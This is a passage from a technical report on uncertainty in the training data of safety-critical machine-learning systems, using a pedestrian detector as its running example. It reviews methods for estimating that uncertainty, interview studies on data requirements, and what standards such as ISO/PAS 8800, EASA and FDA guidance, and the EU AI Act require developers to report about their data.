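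One proposal for handling a range of possible values is to ask whether the planned action is justified across the whole range. Suppose annotators mark a pedestrian in 5% of dusk frames but may have missed up to half of the pedestrians. The true share of dusk frames with a pedestrian then lies between 5% and 10%. If a braking threshold is acceptable at both ends of that range, the developer can use it without finding the exact share. If it is acceptable only at 5%, the developer needs thermal camera data, or a justified assumption about how many pedestrians the annotators missed, before relying on it.

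## Can a trained model show what its training data lack?

Checking a million frames by hand is slow, so a developer may hope that the trained detector will report high uncertainty wherever its training data were thin. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes uncertainty estimates as a form of "self-assessment" that implicitly marks out the domain in which a model works properly. A safety engineer could then require, for example, that software give no result on a medical scan unless it is 99.5% certain. This rule works only if the uncertainty estimate is reliable, and the five networks in the earlier example missed a wheelchair user with almost no uncertainty.

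### Mapping where the data are thin

Gu and Easwaran (2019), in *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS* (cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under software control), start with a classifier that used two sensor readings to predict whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply right. The classifier was almost 100% accurate on its training examples but 66% accurate on test examples that lay away from them, and its confidence stayed high even where it had no training examples. Gu and Easwaran therefore look at the training inputs as well as the model's output.

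Their method treats each feature of the data, such as brightness or distance, as an axis. The training examples lie inside a box whose sides run from the smallest to the largest value of each feature. They imagine "empty" points spread evenly through this box and build a classifier that separates training points from empty points. Training data are scarce in the regions where the classifier finds mostly empty points.

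The classifier is a decision tree, which cuts the box in two at some value of one feature and then cuts the pieces again. Each region is a smaller box whose limits an engineer can read, such as "brightness below 40, distance above 30 metres". Nobody has to generate the empty points, because the share of them on each side of a cut equals the share of the box's length on that side.

The tree chooses cuts by the Gini index, which is 0.5 for an even mixture of two kinds of point and 0 for a single kind. Before each cut, it counts as many empty points as training points, so the index starts at 0.5. Suppose 90% of the frames lie in the brighter half of the brightness range. A cut in the middle lowers the average index to about 0.40, whereas it would stay at 0.5 if the frames were evenly spread. The tree stops dividing a box when several successive cuts gain almost nothing. It also favours important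 features and wide boxes, to avoid making many thin slices along an irrelevant axis.

Each final box R gets a score:

$$S(R)=\sum_i f_i\,\frac{n}{n+w_iE}$$

Here n is the number of training examples in the box, f_i is the importance of feature i, w_i is the box's width on that feature as a fraction of the full range, and E is the total number of examples divided by the number of features. With 1,000 training frames and two features of importance 0.5 each, E is 500. A box that spans half of each range and contains 400 frames scores 400/650, or 0.62. The same box with 10 frames scores 0.04. The system rejects a prediction if the score is below a threshold or, in classification, if the model's probability is too low. A conventional controller or human operator then takes over.

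Gu and Easwaran tested this on four datasets with 21 to 30 features. On two regression tasks, predicting silica in iron ore and the torques of a robot arm, rejecting predictions with very low scores reduced both the average and the largest errors. The classification results were more mixed. Some are shown below, all for predictions that had already passed the threshold on the model's own probability.

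| Task and model | Threshold on the box score | Accuracy at or above it | Accuracy below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, neural network | 0.2 | 91.6% | 82.1% |
| Breast cancer, support vector machine | 0.6 | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Wall-following robot, neural network | 0.3 | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| Wall-following robot, Gaussian process | 0.3 | 98.9% | 96.0% |

The first row is the most encouraging, because the score separated good predictions from worse ones even though the network's average probability was nearly the same in both groups (0.992 and 0.981). In the second and third rows, the score added nothing useful. Gu and Easwaran drew the test examples at random from the same datasets, so the experiment mostly compares well-covered regions with thinly covered ones and gives little evidence about a group that is missing altogether.

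Gu and Easwaran state that the method suits only tables with few features, that the score is heuristic, and that accurate importance values are hard to get. For the pedestrian detector, a tree built on brightness and distance would show that dusk frames are scarce, but it would miss any feature that nobody had recorded, as a coverage score would. For images, they suggest replacing pixels with features that a trained network extracts, which makes the map depend on what that network learned.

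### Disagreement and distance

Ensembles and distance-based estimators work on images directly. Training makes the networks in an ensemble give similar answers on frames like those in the training data, but leaves them free to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement should rise on unfamiliar inputs. The computing resources needed grow in proportion to the number of networks. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, consider this impractical for large models and real-time use.

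A distance-based estimator needs only one network. The network turns each image into a list of internal features, and the estimator measures how far a new image's features lie from those of the training images. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) describes a version that uses the nearest training examples. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when these neighbours have conflicting labels, and epistemic uncertainty is high when all of them are far away.

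Distance-based detection is limited by the network's features, which it learns only in so far as they help it separate its labels. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to pick out pictures of dogs by their distance from the training data in feature space. The method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The training task had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

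The problem persisted in larger networks trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real estimator has, and it still could not cleanly separate the harder sets. Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions that helped with one unfamiliar set made the method worse on others. So a developer would need pictures of wheelchair users to tune the estimator for them.

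The dog test is harsh in one respect, because "dog" was not among the possible answers. The detector has a correct answer for a wheelchair user, and it may give that answer without flagging the input as unusual, which would be harmless. The dangerous case is a wheelchair user whose features fall among those of shopping trolleys.

For ensembles, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the incompleteness of epistemic estimates, separate two causes of variation between trained models. One is the training procedure, such as the random starting values, and the other is the particular sample of data. The total variance is

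$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat y\mid D)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y\mid D]\big),$$

where D is the dataset and γ stands for the random choices in training. Networks trained on one dataset with different starting values vary only through γ, so their disagreement leaves out the last term. To see how much this matters, Jiménez and colleagues invented a curve with known noise, drew 20 datasets from it and trained 10 networks on each. A standard ensemble of 10 networks underestimated the variance across these 200 models. Where the curve was hard to learn and the noise was nearly zero, the ensemble was also wrong in a systematic way, and it reported high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty. A developer who trusted that split would conclude that more data could not help.

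Adding the missing term would still not be enough in the wheelchair case, because the term accounts only for other datasets from the same source, and those would probably have the same gap. Jiménez and colleagues advise people working on safety-critical systems to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and to check for bias separately, using held-out data or expert judgement.

### Comparing estimates with a known answer

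Nobody knows the true uncertainty of a photograph, so most tests of uncertainty estimators use a substitute task, usually spotting unfamiliar inputs. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built data whose true uncertainty they could calculate. They kept the inputs of 13 real tables and generated the target values by drawing a function at random from a known family and adding noise of known size. They could then work out which functions remained plausible given the training sample. The noise is the true aleatoric uncertainty, and the true epistemic uncertainty is the model's expected error beyond that noise, averaged over the plausible functions.

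They ran 17 methods on 312 such tasks and measured how well each method ranked the inputs by uncertainty, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. The correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The best two methods used Gaussian processes, a statistical technique in which uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the full expected error, which includes the model's bias. This fits what Jiménez and colleagues found with ensembles.

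Wizgall and colleagues also asked whether the two estimates were separate. Accurate estimates would be somewhat correlated, because the true quantities had a correlation of 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was measured as the spread of plausible functions. One form of boosted decision trees produced estimates with a correlation of 1.00, so both ranked the inputs identically. For an ordinary ensemble of neural networks, the correlation was 0.36. Overall, Wizgall and colleagues consider the mixing of the two estimates less severe than earlier work suggested.

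*Position* (2025), a different paper with the same short title, on uncertainty in language-model agents, is less favourable. It cites findings that aleatoric estimators detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, and that epistemic estimators predict disagreement among annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Wizgall and colleagues, who tested only the prediction of numerical values from tables. The detector classifies images, so the evidence in *Position* seems more relevant to it. If *Position* is right, a high epistemic reading on a dusk frame might only mean that the frame is blurred, in which case filming more at dusk would produce more blurred frames.

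A further experiment by Wizgall and colleagues shows that the substitute task mostly measures distance from the training data. They trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wines and tested how well each could pick out red wines. Simple distance from the training data achieved an AUROC of 0.98, and the better estimators matched it. The researchers then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data but differed in how their measurements combined. The best estimator, an ensemble, scored 0.67, and one of the two Gaussian-process methods that had done best overall fell to 0.53. A classifier trained on both kinds of wine scored 0.95, so the measurements were enough to tell them apart. A wheelchair user at dusk, a corner case in EASA's terms, poses the same difficulty.

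Manchingal and colleagues argue that the problem is the use of a single probability, which cannot distinguish ignorance from a balanced forecast. They favour models that output a set of probabilities, for example "between 0.01 and 0.9". They report that such models are better than ensembles and Bayesian methods at detecting unfamiliar images on a standard benchmark. This result calls for caution because they were testing their own methods, and because the ranking of estimators in the wine experiment changed with the choice of unfamiliar inputs.

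### Choosing the explanation by the type of uncertainty

Even when an uncertainty estimate is good enough to use, an engineer still needs to know what caused the uncertainty. Some methods mark the pixels that matter most, taking the model's uncertainty into account. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead propose choosing the type of explanation according to the type of uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the usual explanation and reports that the model lacks training for this input. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual, which they define as the nearest training example with a different label. If both are low, it lists the features that contributed most to the prediction.

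The counterfactual links a doubtful prediction to a specific training example. If the detector calls a dim shape a post, for instance, the counterfactual might be a frame of a person standing in similar light, and an engineer could check that frame's label.

Zhu and colleagues tested their proposal on ten small tables of data, averaging over 100 runs. With an estimator based on neighbouring examples, examples with higher aleatoric uncertainty tended to have closer counterfactuals in all ten tables, with correlations between uncertainty and distance from −0.45 to −0.89. This is partly because the estimator gives high aleatoric uncertainty where neighbours have different labels, so the nearest example with a different label is bound to be close. With an ensemble, the correlation was weaker, and it was positive in two tables.

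They also expected lists of important features to become less stable as aleatoric uncertainty rose. With the neighbour-based estimator, this happened in seven of the ten tables, and in nine after they discarded the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. With the ensemble, discarding those cases weakened the relation in five tables. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to show the effect of discarding uncertain cases. The counterfactual for the most uncertain image made no sense. They measured stability and distance but did not run tests with users.

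In the five-network example, both kinds of uncertainty are near zero, so this scheme would treat the wrong answer as suitable for a feature list. The list might still be useful. If it gave the wheels as the main reason for "no pedestrian", an engineer would see the problem at once, but only if somebody had chosen to examine that image.

### How a network learns each example

Other methods look at the training examples. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) record the probability a model gives to each example's label after every epoch (a full pass through the training data). The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence. This is the model's confidence in the label, not an assessor's confidence in a claim. The standard deviation of the probabilities is the example's variability. Here are four invented frames, all labelled "pedestrian", over five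 epochs.

| Frame | Probability of the label | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear adult at noon | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Dim shape at dusk | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Litter bin, wrongly labelled | 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Wheelchair user at dusk, correctly labelled | 0.02, 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

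Swayamdipta and colleagues call the first kind easy to learn, the second ambiguous, and the last two hard to learn. On four language datasets, most examples were easy, and the hard ones were often mislabelled. WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles whose labels people had checked thoroughly, had fewer hard examples than SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. Training on only the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande gave 78.7% accuracy on held-out puzzles, against 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the full set. On a separately collected test, the ambiguous third gave 87.6% and the full set 86.0%. However, training failed when the most ambiguous examples selected made up less than about a quarter of the data.

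Ambiguous examples are therefore often worth keeping. This is consistent with Scholz's finding that removing ambiguous pedestrians reduced false alarms, because he measured disagreement among people, and a model's answers can swing back and forth on an example that people find clear.

The last two rows of the table have nearly the same coordinates, although one label is wrong and the other is right. A correctly labelled example can be as hard to learn as a mislabelled one if the training data contain nothing else like it. A developer who automatically deleted all hard-to-learn frames would remove the litter bin and the only evidence about wheelchair users at dusk, so a person has to look at the frames before anyone deletes them.

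An example's place on the map can also change with the type of model. *Data-IQ* (2022) sorts examples by aleatoric uncertainty instead of variability, which was more consistent across models in its experiments, mainly on tabular data. If a model gives an example's label a probability of 0.5 after every epoch, the example's variability is zero but its aleatoric uncertainty is at its maximum. *Data-IQ* does not identify which attributes make an example hard, and it recommends that experts check the results. For the detector, it would produce a list of difficult frames, and someone would have to notice that most came from a car with a dirty windscreen.

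### Which faults show, and when

A model can help find isolated wrong labels, because they conflict with the many similar examples that are labelled correctly. It can also help find ambiguous images, and thinly covered regions if its features distinguish them from the rest of the data. Consistent errors are harder to find. If annotators always labelled wheelchair users "no pedestrian", a network would learn the rule easily, and the mislabelled frames would appear on the map as easy to learn. A group missing from the data would not appear on the map, and an ensemble or a distance measure may not react to its members if they resemble something the network has already learned.

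Timing also limits the use of this evidence. If the frames come with descriptive features, a developer can build Gu and Easwaran's tree before training the detector, but a map of easy and hard examples takes a full training run and an ensemble takes several. By then the developer has paid to collect and label the data. Training a small pilot model on the first batch of frames would give some of the findings earlier, mainly those about labels and ambiguity.

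An estimate of unfamiliarity comes even later, because the model can produce it only after receiving an unfamiliar input. On the road, the brake should already be acting by then. A developer who wants to check the estimate beforehand needs frames of wheelchair users at dusk, and can test the detector directly on those frames.

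## Why is uncertainty in training data seldom explained?

Assessors cannot rely on a trained model to reveal a group that is missing from its data, so they depend on the developer to look for such gaps and report them. Dey and Lee (2022) argue in *Are We Training with The Right Data?* that machine-learning experts concentrate on explaining models and give too little attention to explaining the uncertainty of the training data. They add that developers lack a transparent, systematic way to assess whether data are fit for use before training.

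Dey and Lee make these claims to motivate a method for combining experts' beliefs about a dataset, and their abstract gives no figures for either claim. The literature mostly supports the claim about attention if it means that research on data uncertainty seldom reaches the people who judge a system, but contradicts it if it means that few researchers study the subject.

### Data uncertainty under other names

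Safety researchers were writing about gaps in training data well before 2022. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) discusses the uncertainty that arises when a training set comes from a different distribution than the data the system will encounter. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which examines the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, points out that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers template arguments that include claims about the "adequacy of data", to answer concerns that the data are too few, too uniform or unvalidated. The same line of work includes Gu and Easwaran's tree for finding thinly covered regions and the ontology of Vonderhaar and colleagues, who treat high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the training data do not cover everything the model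 may encounter.

In *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, Förster, Hagn and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on methods that make a model's outputs understandable to people. They searched for papers on uncertainty in the data, the model, the explanation method and the human user. Their search on data, which used phrases such as "data quality", "missing data" and "outdated data", returned 241 papers, compared with 196 for model uncertainty.

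These figures suggest that data get more attention than models, but they count search results, which can include papers that mention "data quality" in the abstract but are about something else. Eight annotators screened all 923 search results and kept 52, and following up citations added another 40. The selected papers on data uncertainty usually deal with one narrow setting, such as detecting poisoned data in vehicle networks, and most concern errors in input values rather than labels. Förster and colleagues find it unclear how data uncertainty carries through to predictions, explanations and users.

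They reach a similar conclusion about model uncertainty, which researchers have many ways to quantify but have made little effort to explain to users. This weakens Dey and Lee's contrast between models and data. Researchers do explain models by showing which inputs drove a prediction, but users seldom learn how uncertain the prediction is, regardless of whether the uncertainty comes from the data or the model.

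Reviews of safety research give a less clear picture. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) sorts 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 into six topics: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification. Training data is not one of the six, but the review covered only methods that work on the algorithm or the structure of the system, and its search terms did not mention data, so it would have missed many papers on dataset coverage. Its background section does cite a project that used an international data quality standard to certify the quality of data repositories at three organisations.

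In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) reviewed 140 papers from selected journals and conferences. They found 38 on putting machine learning into safety-critical systems and 36 on checking whether the result is safe, although they had expected far more of the first kind. But at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium they found no paper in six years on the safety of systems with machine-learning components, and at a second transport conference they found only a couple. They counted papers on safety, not on data, so this is indirect evidence, but it suggests that the research community closest to the pedestrian detector was slow to ask safety questions of any kind.

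### Explanation tools that start from the model

The most common type of explanation is feature attribution, which shows how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) notes that feature attribution disregards the effect of the training data. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that most reviews of the field focus on algorithms and models. They have a reason to stress this, because they are introducing a data-centred review, but their description fits the methods in common use.

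Training data attribution instead identifies the training examples that most influenced a prediction. If the detector rejects a wheelchair user at dusk, this method might return frames of shopping trolleys and parked bicycles. An engineer could then guess that the dataset has no wheelchair users at dusk. But the method can only return examples that are in the dataset, and it doesn't measure uncertainty about the dataset as a whole.

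Few practitioners seem to use training data attribution. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten practitioners, among whom the method was not well known and therefore not used. The interviews also confirmed that data quality is often the most important factor in a model's performance, and showed that developers choose data mainly by experience. Practitioners can therefore care about data and still have no tool for explaining it. Ten interviews are a small sample, but together with the reviews they make the design of explanation tools one of the better-supported reasons why uncertainty in training data is seldom explained.

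Some tools do summarise the training data. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (2025) describes "data-centric" explanations that can show patterns, biases and inconsistencies in a dataset, and combines them with feature attribution in a dashboard for healthcare experts.

### Missing data requirements

A developer can explain how training data falls short only if there is a statement of what it should contain. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with ten practitioners about how they write such statements. Eight worked at five companies in car-making, automated driving, telecommunications, industrial cameras and deep-learning optimisation, and two were academic researchers with industry experience. Their roles included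 function developer, data scientist, requirements engineer and functional safety manager.

Six of the ten described a lack of criteria for completeness or of requirements for variety in the data. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another was required to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and did not know what that meant. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, and developers often chose it by unwritten habits. Five found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. One of them explained that ISO 26262 sets acceptable failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software.

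Three interviewees also said that an unclear operational domain made it hard to specify the data. Heyn and colleagues also report, as a separate problem, that the domain sometimes depends on the data available. If the domain is defined by the available frames, there is no gap between the domain and the data to explain.

The study also covered runtime monitors, programs that check a model while it operates. Because the standards fit machine learning poorly, companies often base the safety of the whole system on the monitor. One interviewee objected that "the safety is now moved from the model to the monitor", when it should depend on both. Engineers who argue for safety this way have little reason to examine the training data. Another interviewee reported that using a monitor as a second check on detections lowered the rate of true positives, which for an emergency brake would mean more missed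 pedestrians.

In *Identifying and managing data quality requirements*, Pradhan, Heyn and Knauss (2023) give a similar but more detailed account. They worked with a large Swedish supplier of driver-assistance systems and interviewed eight experts, five of them from the supplier. They write that the field has no accepted process for defining and continuously testing data quality. They add, citing a 2019 study by other researchers, that most assessments rest on undocumented expert knowledge. They propose a framework that links data problems to quality attributes and possible solutions, and they checked the framework with a focus group.

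Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice* ("RE" stands for requirements engineering), found more mixed results. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about labelling data for automated driving. The companies typically kept labelling guidelines under version control and used standards, including the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. Yet one interviewee called the definition of labelling requirements "mostly an ad hoc process", and teams often rewrote the rules after finding a gap mid-project. One unresolved question was whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

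These findings are consistent if one separates rules for labelling data from rules for collecting it. Companies have written a lot about how to label a frame, but Heyn's interviewees could not say how many frames of each kind they needed. A reader could not tell from a well-kept labelling guide that the detector's dataset lacks wheelchair users.

The three studies are not fully independent. Knauss is an author of all three, and a related paper, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), appears to use the same interviews as Saeeda and colleagues. Most of the interviewees worked on cars in Europe, and because they are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether some took part in more than one study. Even so, missing data requirements are the cause with the most direct evidence, because people who do the work described the problem in specific terms.

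### Responsibility for the whole chain

In the most recent interviews, also from Gothenburg but by different researchers, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) spoke to 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026 for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Nine of the 16 worked on automotive and safety-critical systems. The interviews showed that teams were responsible for a particular data source, model or check, but nobody was responsible for the chain connecting them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

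For the detector, one firm might deliver the million frames its contract requires, and a second might label them with the agreed accuracy. The engineers who train the network might then reach their target score on the test frames and report it to the safety engineer. Every team would have met its target, but none of the targets covered wheelchair users. Annotators may not know enough to raise the matter, since one of the people Saeeda and colleagues interviewed said that annotators sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things.

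This evidence is direct but limited. Gopinath and colleagues attribute the point about ownership to two interviewees, and a single researcher sorted the interviews into themes.

Some gaps go unexplained because the people who hold the data cannot see them. An interviewee who analyses fleet data told Gopinath and colleagues that the most severe crashes destroy the recording equipment in the car. The interviewee estimated that a team with 10,000 recorded crashes lacks the most important 10%, which account for 95% of fatal accidents. Only an outside source, such as police reports, would reveal the gap.

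In 2021, Sambasivan and colleagues described "data cascades" in high-stakes AI, in which models fail downstream because people undervalue data work. Their title quotes the view that "everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, reports that these cascades can lower accuracy and produce persistent biases, and that attention has gradually shifted from models towards data. Gopinath and colleagues found that defects spread even in organisations with mature development practices, because engineers struggle to trace a defect once a model has been trained on it. More respect for data work would therefore solve only part of the problem.

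### Incentives and secrecy

Many authors hold that the profession rewards work on models more than work on data. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI (DCAI)* (2022), for instance, calls data work "often invisible and underappreciated" and attributes this to the usual focus on optimising models. The claim is plausible, but supporting it would require comparing the pay, promotion or publication records of people who do the two kinds of work.

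There is better evidence that companies save money on data. People interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described low-paid annotators, a team that halved its manual checks and then found errors in the unchecked data, and a project that skipped early planning to cut costs and later had poor coverage of edge cases. One interviewee estimated that repairing such errors costs three times as much as labelling properly. These accounts show that companies underinvest in data, which could happen even if they rewarded data work as well as model work.

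Confidentiality has the weakest support as a general cause. In the study by Heyn and colleagues, one interviewee said a component was a black box because the supplier did not want to reveal all the details, but this referred to the inner workings of a neural network, not the data behind it. A supplier might well keep its data secret for the same commercial reasons, but the interview does not establish that.

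### Models trained on someone else's data

Secrecy about data matters most when the developer buys part of the model. Many developers start from a backbone, a network that another organisation has trained on a large collection of images, and train it further on their own frames. If the detector's developer keeps the backbone fixed and trains only the final layers, the features that distinguish one shape from another come entirely from the supplier's images. If training on those images did not require the network to separate wheelchairs from trolleys, their features may overlap, as those of dogs and cats did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The developer could then describe its own million frames perfectly without describing the data that caused the error.

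The integrator, the company that builds the bought component into its product, cannot count how many of the supplier's images show each condition, check their labels or draw a random sample from them. It can test the finished detector on its own frames, but only for the groups it has thought to film.

A further difficulty, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), is that developers train large AI models on huge, uncurated datasets and may update them without notice, so users cannot anticipate or verify how the risks change. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays frozen after certification. An integrator can avoid unannounced changes by keeping a fixed copy of the model in the car, but each new version may have been trained on different data.

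Undisclosed data can also enter through the labels. One engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues described labels produced by a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), and most of the labels only needed to be good enough. A developer who labels frames this way still depends on what the labelling model learned, even if they train the whole detector in-house.

This account of bought-in models is based mainly on reasoning about how suppliers build and sell them, with only scattered examples from the interviews. Researchers propose better records for these models. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends that developers version pre-trained parts, make them traceable, and include known limits of coverage in the record of where training data came from. An integrator could ask for such a record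 in the purchase contract, though it would list only the limits the supplier had found.

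## What do laws and safety standards require developers to say about their data?

A buyer can require a supplier to list the known gaps in its data, but only a law or a widely adopted standard can require this of developers in general. Half of the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed had found nothing suitable in the safety standards their companies used. Lawmakers and standards bodies have since written much more about training data, but they mostly specify what the data must be like and seldom specify how developers should report uncertainty about whether the data meet those requirements.

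### A duty proposed in 2018

Under ISO 26262, engineers write complete safety requirements for software, refine them in steps until they have code, and check each step against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed every software requirement in the standard to see which still work for a trained model.

They measured the loss by giving each checking method 1 point if the standard recommends it and 2 points if the standard highly recommends it. The score is the share of points that belong to methods an engineer can still use. Software with readable logic but no specification scores 0.50 for verification (checking each design step) and 0.52 for testing. Software with a specification but unreadable logic scores 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing. The pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor readable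 logic, so it can score at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that the training set cannot fill the gap left by the specification, because a specification covers every possible input and a training set covers only the examples in it. They propose that developers write requirements for the dataset, collect the data and verify that the data meet them. They also add a requirement that was not in ISO 26262: "The uncertainty in the data set shall be analyzed and quantified." This includes aleatoric uncertainty, such as sensor noise, and epistemic uncertainty, such as differences between the training and test data.

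Under the proposal, a dataset is "adequately representative" if it covers the range of possible inputs and contains more examples where errors would be more dangerous. Such a dataset is not representative by the earlier definition. If a rule requires "representative" data without defining the word, a developer has to choose between two definitions that lead to different datasets.

Salay and Czarnecki divide the cases missing from a dataset into "known unknowns", whose labels follow automatically from those of similar known cases, and "unknown unknowns", which are the rest. Suppose the detector's dataset has wheelchair users at noon but none at dusk. A developer who can state that a pedestrian is still a pedestrian in different light can darken the noon frames and keep their labels, so the wheelchair user at dusk is a known unknown. If the dataset has no wheelchair users at any hour, the developer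 has no such frames to darken, and the case is an unknown unknown.

For unknown unknowns, they suggest simulating rare events, running two different systems in one car and recording where they disagree, detecting novel inputs on the road, or arguing that safety-relevant cases very probably fall outside this group. They do not explain how to calculate that probability. The duty to quantify also has no set unit or threshold. A developer might satisfy it by reporting the camera's noise and a rule-of-three bound on how common wheelchair users are, but a safety assessor would still not know whether the training data were good enough.

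### Standards and guidance for vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles: Safety and artificial intelligence*. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, ahead of a possible full standard. This one extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which deals with harm from systems that work as designed but don't perform well enough. Under it, developers derive dataset requirements from the safety requirements, verify the data, and analyse how shortcomings in the data could make the car unsafe. The results support an assurance argument for safety assessors. ISO standards are voluntary, but a carmaker can require compliance in its contracts.

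The vehicle standards therefore have a counterpart to the first half of Salay and Czarnecki's duty, the analysis. Quantifying the uncertainty is harder, because an analysis can show that wheelchair users are missing from the data without giving the probability that another group is missing too.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning in any industry. ISO and the IEC published the first four parts in 2024, on terminology, measures, management and processes. The series gives developers shared terms and a set of measures, but developers decide which measures matter for their product and what values to accept. A measure such as label richness can be exact without showing whether the detector's frames include wheelchair users. The series is also voluntary, and the scores are seen only by the developer's own staff and anyone the developer shows them to.

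EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning in aviation is more specific. An applicant, meaning the company seeking approval, must define the operational domain and set data quality requirements that include completeness and representativeness. The applicant must also decide whether its evidence on learning and explainability is sufficient, or whether the aircraft needs a further layer of protection against the residual risk. This lets the applicant act on uncertainty without measuring it. A monitor that hands control to a conventional system may be a good way to handle limited data, provided the monitor does not have the same gap. EASA staff review the result. The concept paper is guidance, and in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed regulatory material for trustworthy AI. Given Galibert and colleagues' findings, an applicant still has to rely on expert judgement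 to show that a dataset is complete and representative.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that a company seeking approval describe to FDA reviewers how it collected and labelled its data and how well the data represent the intended patients. It also recommends reporting performance for subgroups of patients, with confidence intervals. FDA guidance does not bind companies, and this draft may change.

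A confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty in a test result. If a tool misses 2 tumours in 100 test scans, the 95% Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. That range accounts for chance in which 100 scans were drawn, but not for the possibility that they all came from hospitals with newer scanners than those in the hospitals that will use the tool.

ISO also has guidance on applying ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, to machine learning. The guidance lists data management and unwanted bias among the sources of risk, and it does not change the requirements of ISO 14971.

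### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes data quality a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. These include certain safety components of regulated products, and systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the wording as lawmakers amended it in July 2026.

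Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". Providers (the Act's term for developers or sellers) must also make the data as complete and error-free as they can for the system's purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting. The article sets no number for any of these requirements. One number could hardly suit both a tumour detector and a recruitment tool, but the article also does not require providers to choose their own and defend it.

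The Act is stricter about testing the finished system. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. For example, a provider might decide that a miss rate above 2% is unacceptable. If the test data lack a group of people, the system can meet the threshold and still perform badly for that group.

Three of the practices that Article 10 lists come close to requiring a statement of doubt:

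- Providers must formulate their assumptions about what the data measure and represent. A developer who labels a frame "hazard" whenever the driver braked would have to write down the assumption that drivers notice hazards.
- Providers must assess the availability, quantity and suitability of the datasets they need.
- Providers must identify "relevant data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance" and how to address them.

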